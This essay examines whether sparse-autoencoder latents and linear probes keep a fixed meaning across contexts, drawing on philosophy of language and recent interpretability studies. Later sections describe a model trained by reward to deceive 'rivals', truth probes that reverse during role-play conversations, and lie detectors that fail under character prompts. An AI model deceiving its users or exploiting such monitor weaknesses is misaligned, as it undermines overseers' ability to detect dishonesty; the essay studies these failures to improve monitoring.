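It might seem that if meaning is use, a latent's meaning must vary, because the same latent can have different effects in different texts. But a language model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a role that a researcher reads from the weights is the same in every conversation. Let $F$ be the calculation that later layers use to turn an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into logits, leaving other tokens aside for simplicity. The effect of a latent with strength $f$ and direction $\mathbf{d}$ is then

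$$\Delta(\mathbf{x}, f) = F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x} - f\mathbf{d})$$

The rule $\Delta$ depends only on the weights and the latent's direction, but its result can also depend on the rest of the activation. If $F$ multiplied the activation by a matrix $M$, the result would be $fM\mathbf{d}$ in every text. Real later layers are nonlinear, so the same rule can give different results in different texts. Similarly, the word "I" refers to different people depending on who is speaking, under the fixed rule that it refers to the speaker.

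The invented full-stop latent is another example. It promotes a capital letter when the reply is going to continue, and it promotes ending the reply after the last sentence. One description of its role covers both effects: "a sentence has ended, so begin another if the reply is unfinished, and otherwise stop."

Philosophers of neuroscience have debated the same reply, that MT might always be able to signal both motion and depth but use different abilities at different times. Burnston objects that a theory of brain function should explain what MT actually contributes, which varies. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, answers that science also looks for generalisations, which have to cover what a part can do even when it isn't doing it. For example, MT can still signal motion when a monkey looks at a still picture. Barack accepts that some changes to the surrounding network do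 alter what a part can do. Further training could do this to a language model, so a role read from the weights holds only for one version of the model.

Even for a single version, the reply proves too much, because fixed weights guarantee a fixed rule $\Delta$ for *every* direction, including a random one or the polysemantic neuron for academic citations and Korean text. A complete statement of the rule could be almost as long as a description of all the later layers, and so no more useful as a label than a list of every activating input. Burnston similarly argues, against the claim that MT always performs the same computation, that a description general enough to cover everything MT does would also fit almost every other brain area.

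A latent's role in the network is useful as a label only if a short description of that role predicts the latent's effects. Such a description is most likely to exist near the end of the network, where the latent's direction passes almost straight into the logits. The final rescaling step still depends on the rest of the activation, so if everything else in the stream doubles in size, the latent's contribution is roughly halved, but it favours the same tokens. In earlier layers, the contribution also passes through attention heads and MLPs that combine it with other information. Liu and Deng's calculations cover only the direct path to the logits and the next layer's attention, so they can miss effects along other paths.

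The experiments on output labels don't fill this gap. Liu and Deng tested each latent on the text that activated it most strongly. Arad and colleagues calculated each output score from a single neutral prompt. They tested steering on 50 prompts but averaged the results, as TokenChange does with its snippets. Averages can hide differences between texts. If a latent raised a token's logit by 2 in half the snippets and lowered it by 2 in the other half, the average would be zero. For the full-stop latent, most full stops come in the middle of a reply, so the average would suggest the label "next word starts with a capital". To find out whether a latent's short label is true of its effects, researchers have to intervene on the latent in many different texts and look at the result for each text separately.

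## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether each of thousands of latents has the same effect in different texts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes one latent in many texts, records how the logits change each time, and measures how similar the changes are. Earlier studies had found that steering works better on some prompts than on others, and sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. FEGA is a way to check whether such differences follow a pattern.

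### Removing one latent in many texts

The study used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for the residual stream after layer 12. For each text on which latent $j$ was active, the researchers encoded the activation with the autoencoder to get a list of strengths $\mathbf{z}$. They decoded the list twice, once unchanged and once with the strength of latent $j$ set to zero. They then ran the model's remaining layers on each reconstruction and subtracted one set of logits from the other. Both runs used reconstructions because an autoencoder never rebuilds the original activation exactly, and using the original in one run would let the reconstruction error distort the comparison.

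When the two runs enter the later layers, they differ by

$$D(\mathbf{z} - z_j\mathbf{e}_j) - D(\mathbf{z}) = -z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $\mathbf{e}_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the latent's direction. The other terms cancel. The amount $z_j$ varies from text to text, but the direction is always the same. So if removing the latent pushes the logits one way in one text and a different way in another, the difference must arise in the later layers.

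FEGA then compares the changes in the logits. It scales each change to length 1, which leaves only its direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ texts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

If every change points the same way, $C = 1$. Hoang and colleagues count a latent's effect as a single direction if $C$ is at least 0.8.

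A latent's effects can follow a simple pattern and still produce a lower score, because $C$ averages over pairs of texts. Suppose that removing a latent lowers the logit of one token in five texts and the logit of a different token in five others. Of the 45 pairs of texts, 20 have a similarity of 1 and 25 have a similarity of zero, so $C = 20/45 \approx 0.44$. If the removal instead lowered a token's logit in five texts and raised the same token's logit in the other five, those 25 pairs would have a similarity of −1, and $C$ would be $(20 - 25)/45 \approx -0.11$. FEGA therefore also checks whether the effects lie in both directions along a single line, along a few separate directions, or in a space of few dimensions, such as a plane. Effects that spread over many dimensions count as *diffuse*. When a latent's effects fit none of these descriptions, FEGA leaves their geometry undefined.

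### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues describe two roles that a latent might have, using terms from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of one. A *value-like* latent is tied to the same information wherever it is active. For example, a latent for Paris might contribute the same information to a question about the capital of France and to a comparison of tourist destinations. A *pointer-like* latent supports the same operation, such as copying an earlier word, on whatever material the prompt contains.

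They looked for the two kinds with five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Role it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier run of random words and give the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt has assigned to certain trigger words | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
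| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing a few examples | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country that a city is in | Value-like |

One copying prompt contains the words "all berry enlarged" in a list of unrelated words and ends with "all berry". The right answer is "enlarged". Nothing the model learned in training favours that word, so the model has to find it in the prompt.

For the first four tasks, the researchers selected latents that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts and were similarly reliable across groups of prompts with different templates or examples. This gave a set of 4 to 78 latents for each task and dictionary. The researchers then tested the effect of removing each set on prompts that the model had answered correctly. In one dictionary, removing the nine latents selected for Word Content reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine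 other latents with similar activity reduced it to 93.6% on average. Removing the selected latents reduced accuracy more than removing the comparison latents in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, but in the weakest case accuracy fell only to 95.7%.

For RAVEL, an automated search looked for latents that control only a city's country. Copying their strengths from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should change the answer from "France" to "Japan" without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. The search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents per dictionary. The largest set is a fifth of its dictionary, so many of its latents probably have little to do with countries in particular.

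### How often the effect is a single direction

The table combines the pointer-like results from three types of dictionary and lists the value-like results separately. It leaves out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable texts.

| | Pointer-like, all dictionaries | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents tested | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
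| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line or a few separate directions | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

The figure of 239 counts selections, so a latent selected for two tasks is counted twice. Of the 80 selections that FEGA could map, 74 had diffuse effects and only 3 had an effect in a single direction. Hoang and colleagues point out that diffuse effects fit the role of a pointer. A latent that helps the model copy should affect the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another.

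The value-like results are more surprising, because one might expect a latent tied to one fact to affect the same few words each time. Effects along a single direction were just as rare, occurring in no more than 1.2% of the latents in any dictionary. Effects within a few dimensions were more common, at 14% to 36%. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" latent might make another country more likely in one sentence and another language more likely in the next.

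Only 12 of the value-like latents had a few clearly separate directions. A latent would be expected to show this pattern if it had a short list of functions, each for its own kind of context, which is how Burnston recommends describing brain areas. The invented full-stop latent, which promotes a capital letter or the end of the reply, would show it too. So the study gives little support to labels that list two or three alternative effects, although FEGA could miss an alternative that occurs in fewer than a tenth of the texts.

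These results cover one layer of one small model, prompts with a rigid format, and at most 64 texts per latent. FEGA also left the geometry undefined for two-thirds of the pointer-like selections and for 38% to 62% of the value-like latents. Those latents failed the test for a single direction, but the test is so strict that effects with an average similarity of 0.7 would fail it, even though they would have a lot in common.

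FEGA also compares changes over the whole vocabulary, while a label usually concerns a few words. Suppose that removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" by 2. Suppose it also changes the logits of other tokens by a combined length of 4, in a new perpendicular direction each time. The average similarity is then

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 4^2} = 0.2$$

FEGA would not count this as a single direction, but the label "supports the word *France*" would be true in every text. A developer steering with the latent would still have to worry about the other changes, which are larger and harder to predict.

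### Steering at more than one strength

Removing a latent shows its effect only at the strength it already has. Steering can test other strengths, but researchers often check a label by steering with one latent at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, compare this to looking at one cell of a grid. In their *steering grid*, each column is a positive or negative strength, and each row is what the experimenter adds to the activation: one latent's direction, several latents' directions together, or a random direction.

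They tested small chat models on open-ended questions, such as what fascinates them, and on control tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. One latent in Qwen3 1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was active on replies in which the model says that it has no thoughts or feelings. The researchers steered with it while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the replies that contained a disclaimer:

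| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Subtracting the direction reduced disclaimers, as expected from its label, but so did adding it. At +500, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation instead.

Most of these contemplative replies were of poor quality. Only 12 of 96 had a normal variety of words and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard automatic check for broken text flagged none of the contemplative replies, because it detects a word repeated several times in a row but not a repeated phrase. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore regard a latent in Gemma 2 2B, whose label also mentions disclaimers, as their clean example. When they subtracted its direction at a strength of 200, the text stayed as varied as usual, but the model wrote as "we" in every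 reply, up from 5.6%. Disclaimers fell only from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most replies contained both a disclaimer and the "we" voice, which the label doesn't mention.

The Qwen label may have been too narrow. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the texts that most strongly activate the latent to two new AI labellers, and both described introspective reflection without mentioning disclaimers. That description covers the disclaimers as well as the contemplative voice. Two labellers who saw only steered replies wrote "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". A broader label like these would fit both voices, but it would not predict which one appears at which strength.

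It's also debatable whether a label must hold at such strengths. A strength of 500 adds a vector about a third as long as the average activation in the prompt, and ordinary text may never push the model that far along this direction. In Dretske's terms, the experiment may have changed the channel conditions, like a test that overloads a voltmeter. A label that fails only at such strengths could still be good enough for monitoring, but not for steering.

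Other latents behaved more simply. For one in Qwen, the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at a steering strength of −1000 to 98.6% at +500. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers amplified a latent for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities, and the effect matched the label even in control tasks such as recipes. The related vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of the replies to these tasks, compared with none without steering, and most of the replies remained free of repetition.

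To estimate how often a latent switches from one voice to another, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen latents most closely tied to introspective replies, with a rule they had fixed in advance. Across 12,000 replies, the rule flagged one latent, but its steered replies were strings of words and commas, so the screen found no further clean case. However, the rule also missed the disclaimer latent, and Qwen's text was already repetitive at the steering strengths where its style changed, so a clean switch had little chance to appear. They did not run the screen on the other two models, and nobody knows how common such switches are.

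### Steering with several latents together

A latent's effect can also depend on what else the experimenter changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer latent with two other Qwen latents, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos", whose directions are nearly perpendicular to it and to each other. Subtracting any one of the three at a strength of 500 left answers on the control tasks intact. When they subtracted all three, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled some replies with invented words and codes, including one that began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". They conclude that the latents can substitute for one another, but the model needs them jointly to fill its sentences with sensible content.

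Three directions together also produce a longer vector than one. At a strength of 500 each, these three add up to a length of 955, so it is fairer to compare them with one latent at 1,000 than at 500. The choice of comparison makes a large difference. When the researchers added the three directions instead of subtracting them, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 89% of the replies to control tasks. With the philosophy-of-mind latent alone, it appeared in 0% of replies at a strength of 500 and 56% at 1,000.

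Size does not explain the invented codes, however. The researchers also steered in 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the length and angle of the activation by about as much as the three latents did:

| What the researchers subtracted or added | Replies with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents, at 500 each | 7 of 72 |
| One of the three, at 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, at 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
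| Five other sets of three latents, at 500 each | 0 of 360 |

The other sets of three often damaged the text more, but in different ways. The random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third. So the kind of damage depends on the directions. The result also held on Gemma, where adding three latents broke 58% of the replies to control tasks, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. On Llama, subtracting one latent at a matched size did about as much damage as subtracting three, so the combination may not have mattered there.

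The experiment shows that the effect of subtracting one direction can depend on which others are subtracted, and the three separate labels don't indicate this. It does not show that the model *needs* the three latents. The researchers chose them because they are much more active on introspective replies than on control tasks. Steering subtracts the same amount whether or not a latent is active, so in a recipe, where these latents show little activity, it pushes the activation far past the point at which they would be off. Ablating all three would better test whether recipes depend on them.

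### A constant rule with changing results

Even if a feature's effect differs in every text, it might still follow one rule, just as the word "I" always refers to whoever says it. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, calls words like "I", "here" and "now" *indexicals*.

Kaplan explains how they work by separating two kinds of meaning. The *content* of a word is what it contributes on a particular occasion, which for "I" is the person speaking. Its *character* is the rule that determines the content in each context:

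$$\text{character}: \text{contexts} \rightarrow \text{contents}$$

The character of "I" is roughly the rule that it refers to the speaker or writer, and this rule stays the same in every context. Non-indexical expressions also have a character, but theirs gives the same content every time. Kaplan's example is "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", which expresses the same content no matter who says it or when.

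By analogy, a value-like latent would resemble an ordinary word, and a copying latent would resemble "I". Suppose a latent supports whichever word followed the current words earlier in the prompt. Call that word $t(c)$ in prompt $c$. In the simplest case, removing the latent changes the logits by

$$\Delta(c) = -a\,\mathbf{u}_{t(c)}$$

where $a$ is a fixed amount and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is a list with a 1 for token $t$ and zeros for all the others. In any two prompts with different words to copy, the changes are perpendicular. Over 64 prompts with 64 different words, the average similarity $C$ would be exactly zero, and FEGA would find no single direction. But if a researcher recorded the change in the logit of *the word to be copied*, the result would be $-a$ every time.

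A feature with diffuse effects may therefore still follow a rule. FEGA compares the changes token by token, so it detects constant content but can miss a constant character. On this analogy, a copying latent could have a stable meaning, and its label would state the rule "supports the word that came next last time".

Hoang and colleagues did not establish whether any of the 239 selections follows such a rule. They removed the latents in groups, which shows that each group contributes to the task but not what each member does. A latent that responded only to the format at the end of the prompt could also have met the selection criteria, and the researchers say that some of the selected latents may reflect the layout of a task.

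Kaplan distinguishes "I" and "now", whose rules are enough to fix what they refer to in a given context, from "that", which also needs something like a pointing gesture. A copying latent may be similarly incomplete, signaling only that the next word should be a copy while attention heads find the word. The latent and the heads would then carry out the rule together, so using the rule as a label for the latent alone would overstate what the latent does.

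The analogy with words has limits. Linguistic conventions set the character of "I", and competent speakers know that character. A latent has no such conventions, only weights adjusted by training. It's also too easy to find *some* function from contexts to effects, as the fixed rule $\Delta$ in the previous section showed. Davies raises the same problem for words in *Communicating by doing something else*, noting that one could always match each context in which people have used a word to the content it had there. Doing so would only summarise the word's history, whereas a character is supposed to guide its use.

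### Travis's objection

Some philosophers doubt that even ordinary words have a character. Travis's *Pragmatics* (1997) is a leading statement of this view. In an example that Clapp quotes, a Japanese maple leaf has turned brown and someone has painted it green for a decoration. Someone sorting leaves by colour can truly call it green, but the same words would be false if said to a botanist who wants to know the leaf's natural colour. "Green" is not an indexical like "I", and there is no obvious rule for working out from the context what counts as green.

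Davies gives a similar list for "black", which might or might not apply to an aluminium kettle covered in soot, one with black paint on it, or a cast-iron kettle that is glowing with heat. Travis accepts that "black" has a constant meaning, which people learn when they learn English, but denies that this meaning, together with the context, settles which kettles count as black.

Kaplan would reply that people could not learn a language or communicate without a rule of this kind. Davies argues instead that a hearer could rely on the activity the speaker is engaged in. Someone who knows that the task is to sort leaves by colour can work out what counts as "green" there without a general rule that covers every task.

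This comparison, too, is only an analogy. Travis's claim is about what people say and whether it is true, and a change in the logits is neither true nor false. A network also differs from a language because its weights and the prompt completely determine what a latent does. But a latent whose effects fit no short rule would resemble Travis's "green", even if it always responded to the same property.

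Researchers could test whether a given latent is more like "I" or "green" by working out a rule from its effects in some prompts and using it to predict its effects in others, preferably of a different kind. For a copying latent, they would compare predictions from the rule "supports the word to be copied" with predictions from a fixed list of tokens that the latent usually promotes. If the rule predicted the new effects well, the comparison with "I" would be apt, but if every new kind of prompt required another exception, the latent would be more like "green". The diffuse effects that Hoang and colleagues found are compatible with both possibilities.

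## Whether a conversation can change what a direction represents

A feature's effects can vary between prompts, but context also builds up within a single conversation. A user might explain that "strawberry" is the name of a new product, or persuade a language model to play a spiritual guru. If the model's activations change in response, a label that was accurate at the start of the conversation could be wrong by the end.

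### Familiar words in a new arrangement

In *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt alone can rearrange a model's activations for familiar words. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a square grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring words and prompted Llama 3.1 8B with the resulting list, without mentioning the grid. They averaged the model's activations over each word's recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Once the list was long enough, the plot looked like the grid.

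In another version, the words were arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected from their ordinary meanings, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

To measure the match without relying on plots, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2$$

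Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose four words form a ring and their activations lie at the corners of a square with side length 1. If the activations follow the order of the ring, all four pairs of neighbours are 1 apart and $E = 8$, because the sum counts each pair twice. If two adjacent words swap places, two of the pairs are at opposite corners and $E$ rises to 12.

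The energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. If the model had only copied pairs from earlier in the list, its learning curve would have been different. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) explains the effect mathematically, tracing it to a general bias of language models towards low-frequency activations.

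Park and colleagues connect their result with conceptual role semantics, which is closely related to the functional-role view of meaning. On such a view, "apple" in this prompt means something like a place on the grid. But the experiment shows that the activations for a word changed, not that a direction came to represent something different. In another test, they arranged the days of the week around a ring in a shuffled order. The two main directions still showed the normal order, while the next two showed the shuffled one, and with enough context the model followed the shuffled order in its predictions. A label such as "position in the normal week" could have stayed true of the two main directions throughout, because the model represented the shuffled order in other directions.

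### A factuality direction that reverses

To test whether a conversation changes what a direction represents, researchers have to keep the direction fixed and see what varies along it as the conversation continues. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They started with yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They ran each question through Gemma 3 27B twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that they had activations for both the true and the false answer, whichever one the model would have chosen. They then fitted a probe to the activations at the answer token to predict whether the answer was factual, and used the probe's direction as their "factuality" direction.

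They summarised how well it separates the answers to a set of $n$ questions with a *margin*, $M$:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - r_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the probe's score for the factual answer to question $i$, and $r_i$ is its score for the other answer. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative total means that the probe mostly ranks the other answer above the factual one. A shift that lowers every score equally leaves the margin unchanged, although it could still cause a monitor with a fixed threshold to give wrong results. The conversation about consciousness described below also caused some shift of this kind.

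In a warm-up test, a user told the model that today was opposite day, and two example questions with false answers followed. Before this exchange, the factuality direction cleanly separated true answers from false ones. Afterwards, false answers scored higher than true ones along that direction, even for new questions about science. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers also reversed, and both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

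Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. So for the remaining experiments, they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data, labeled according to the real facts. The new direction had to work whether or not the prompt asked for false answers.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One, already published, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, but the reversal also happened with the chakra questions, which have clearer answers. The reversal happened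 again when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

The model's own answers are a separate measurement. The table gives the percentage that were factually correct:

| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
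| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The model's answers and the probe's margins usually changed together, but not always. In one test, the model was told in a final exchange that it was under evaluation, and it criticised its earlier replies about chakras. The margin for chakra questions recovered a good deal, but not fully. The margin for general facts fell while accuracy on those questions stayed at 94.8%, so the probe does not simply predict the model's answers.

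In further tests, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious. Among the smaller Gemma models, the 12B version showed a weaker reversal and the 4B version showed little change, possibly because the 4B model is worse at following a long context. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, and that this need not involve any deeper change in its knowledge or beliefs.

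They also tried steering. The factuality direction comes from a token after the model's answer, so they fitted another direction at the token just before it. With no conversation, pushing the activations along this new direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the conversation about chakras, the same push made "yes" less likely. After the one about consciousness, it made "yes" more likely, as it had with no conversation. This is good evidence that steering can have the opposite of its intended effect in some conversations, but it comes from the new direction. Nobody has established how the factuality direction, whose margin reversed, affects the output.

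### Did the probe ever measure truth?

A defender of fixed meanings can reply that the label "factuality" was wrong from the start, like the "coffee" label on the feature that responds to "coffin". If truth always went together with some other property in the data used to fit the probe, the probe may have learned that property instead.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those trials cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

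A small calculation shows how such a probe can reverse while the truth is still present. Let $b$ be 1 or −1 depending on the secret bit, and let $a$ be the prescribed answer, so that $a = b$ for an ally and $a = -b$ for a rival. Suppose that the model stores $b$ at strength 1 in one coordinate and $a$ at strength 3 in another. With allies, the activation is $(b, 3b)$. A probe that keeps its weights small, as Jayabahu's does, will rely on each coordinate in proportion to its strength, so its score is

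$$s = 1 \cdot b + 3 \cdot 3a = b + 9a$$

This is $10b$ for an ally, so the probe is always right, but $b - 9b = -8b$ for a rival, so the probe is always wrong, even though the other coordinate still holds the bit. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial would use only that coordinate.

Jayabahu measured the real probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trial with bit 1 scores higher than one with bit 0. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means an almost perfect ranking in reverse. The table gives results for trials with rivals, at the last layer:

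| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward to deceive rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which learned to give every rival the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The truth and prescribed-answer labels are identical for allies, so a "truth" probe trained on those trials is also a "prescribed answer" probe. Its AUROCs for the two labels on rival trials must add up to 1, so Gemma's 0.006 for truth is also 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The 0.006 therefore doesn't establish that training taught Gemma to hide or discard the truth. The Llama result shows that this aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one.

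The perfect scores in the last column need careful interpretation because the probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples and may read a copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit outright. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma but reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was reading something the model had computed. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in that version. A probe's ability to read the bit also doesn't prove that the model uses it. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

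Fitting a new probe for every condition can also create an apparent change in what a direction represents. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. Under one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every ally trial correctly. But frozen probes aren't always more reliable. One that was perfect when the prompt stated the bit fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer it.

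Lampinen and colleagues kept the same direction throughout each conversation, so refitting can't explain the reversals. Aliasing between the true answer and the prescribed one is a good explanation for the opposite-day result. But the researchers had already added opposite-day examples to the fitting data, which is the kind of remedy Jayabahu recommends, and the direction still reversed in the later conversations.

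Their remedy separates truth from only one rival property. On opposite day, the model follows a rule for giving false answers, but nothing suggests that the assistant has changed its view of the facts. So truth and "what the speaker would sincerely maintain" may still have coincided throughout the fitting data. They differ in the chakras conversation, where the assistant appears to believe what it is saying.

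The short label "what the current speaker would maintain" fits most of the results. It predicts that the margin will reverse on chakras but not on general science, swing back and forth in an argument, recover when the assistant criticises itself, and stay much the same after a story that nobody presents as fact. It does not predict the drop for general facts after the self-criticism. It was also written to fit results that were already known, so it needs new tests. If it passes them, the direction had one meaning throughout, but a developer who wanted a lie detector would still have to find another direction.

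### Other evidence from role-play

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reach a different result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as Charles Darwin's belief that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They scored each statement with a probe fitted on plain true and false statements, using a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

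A prompt describing the character was enough to make the model speak convincingly in that role. The false beliefs did score higher relative to other false statements on the same topics, for all 15 characters, but they stayed closer to those statements than to true ones. The effect of further training depended on its kind:

| Further training | Rise in score of the false claims | False claims defended when challenged |
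|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, based on a written account of the character's worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The 0.28 rise was measured on claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people behind them, while the other two rises were measured on different claims. The truth direction itself also moved. A new probe fitted after this training had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the old one. Such training changes the rest of the network by changing its weights, which a conversation cannot do.

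Results from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, help narrow down why role-play barely moved the probe here when a few turns of conversation reversed it in the other study. They prompted three models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. For each question, they collected one false reply in character and one true reply from the model's usual assistant. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the usual assistant would consistently say, even if it fits the character's beliefs.

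At first, the true replies followed the usual system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) and the false ones followed the character's. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers placed both replies after the same character's prompt. They also tested whether detectors confuse truth with *compliance*. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the detector had to prefer "(13)", which is right but disobeys the instruction, to "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

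| Detector fitted on | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

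The new mixture contains statements, negated statements, and questions that the model is prompted to answer falsely. Like the opposite-day examples, those questions separate whether an answer is true from whether it follows the prompt. The resulting probe also passed a test with a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, and it always scored at least 0.900 on the role-play data in all three models. Other, untested confusions probably exist. On the newest model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" detector passed the confusion tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

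One of the three models was Gemma 3 27B, the same model whose factuality direction had reversed. So in that model at least one direction keeps true replies above false ones while the model plays a character who denies the facts. The choice of model therefore can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement. The three studies also differ in other ways:

| | Factuality direction | Historical characters | Characters who reject facts |
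|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Several turns of conversation | A prompt or further training | A prompt |
| Where the probe reads | The "Yes" or "No" of an answer | The end of a user's statement | The end of the model's reply |
| What it compares | The true and false answers to a question | A false statement's score before and after | The true and false replies to a question |

Von Klinski and colleagues draw attention to where the statement appears in the conversation, since a model playing Darwin doesn't have to agree with a claim made by the user. But when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their measurements with the statements in the model's own turn, the results did not change much.

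The kind of comparison probably matters more. For a model trained on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 and the true statements they accepted scored 0.86, so a rise of 0.05 was far too small to reverse the order. A small shift can reverse the order of two answers that start close together. Answers to the questions on consciousness and chakras may have started close together, since before any conversation Gemma correctly answered only 86.4% of the consciousness questions and 77.8% of the chakra questions, compared with 99% for general facts.

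The conversations also differed from the character prompts in that, by the end, the assistant had made a series of claims about the topic of the questions. The prompt for Darwin described his era, his manner and the limits of his knowledge, and left the model to infer the rest. It also made the pretence obvious, as did the stories, which also had little effect. On this reading, the studies are consistent, because open pretence changes little and a reversal requires the assistant to have argued for the claims in its own voice.

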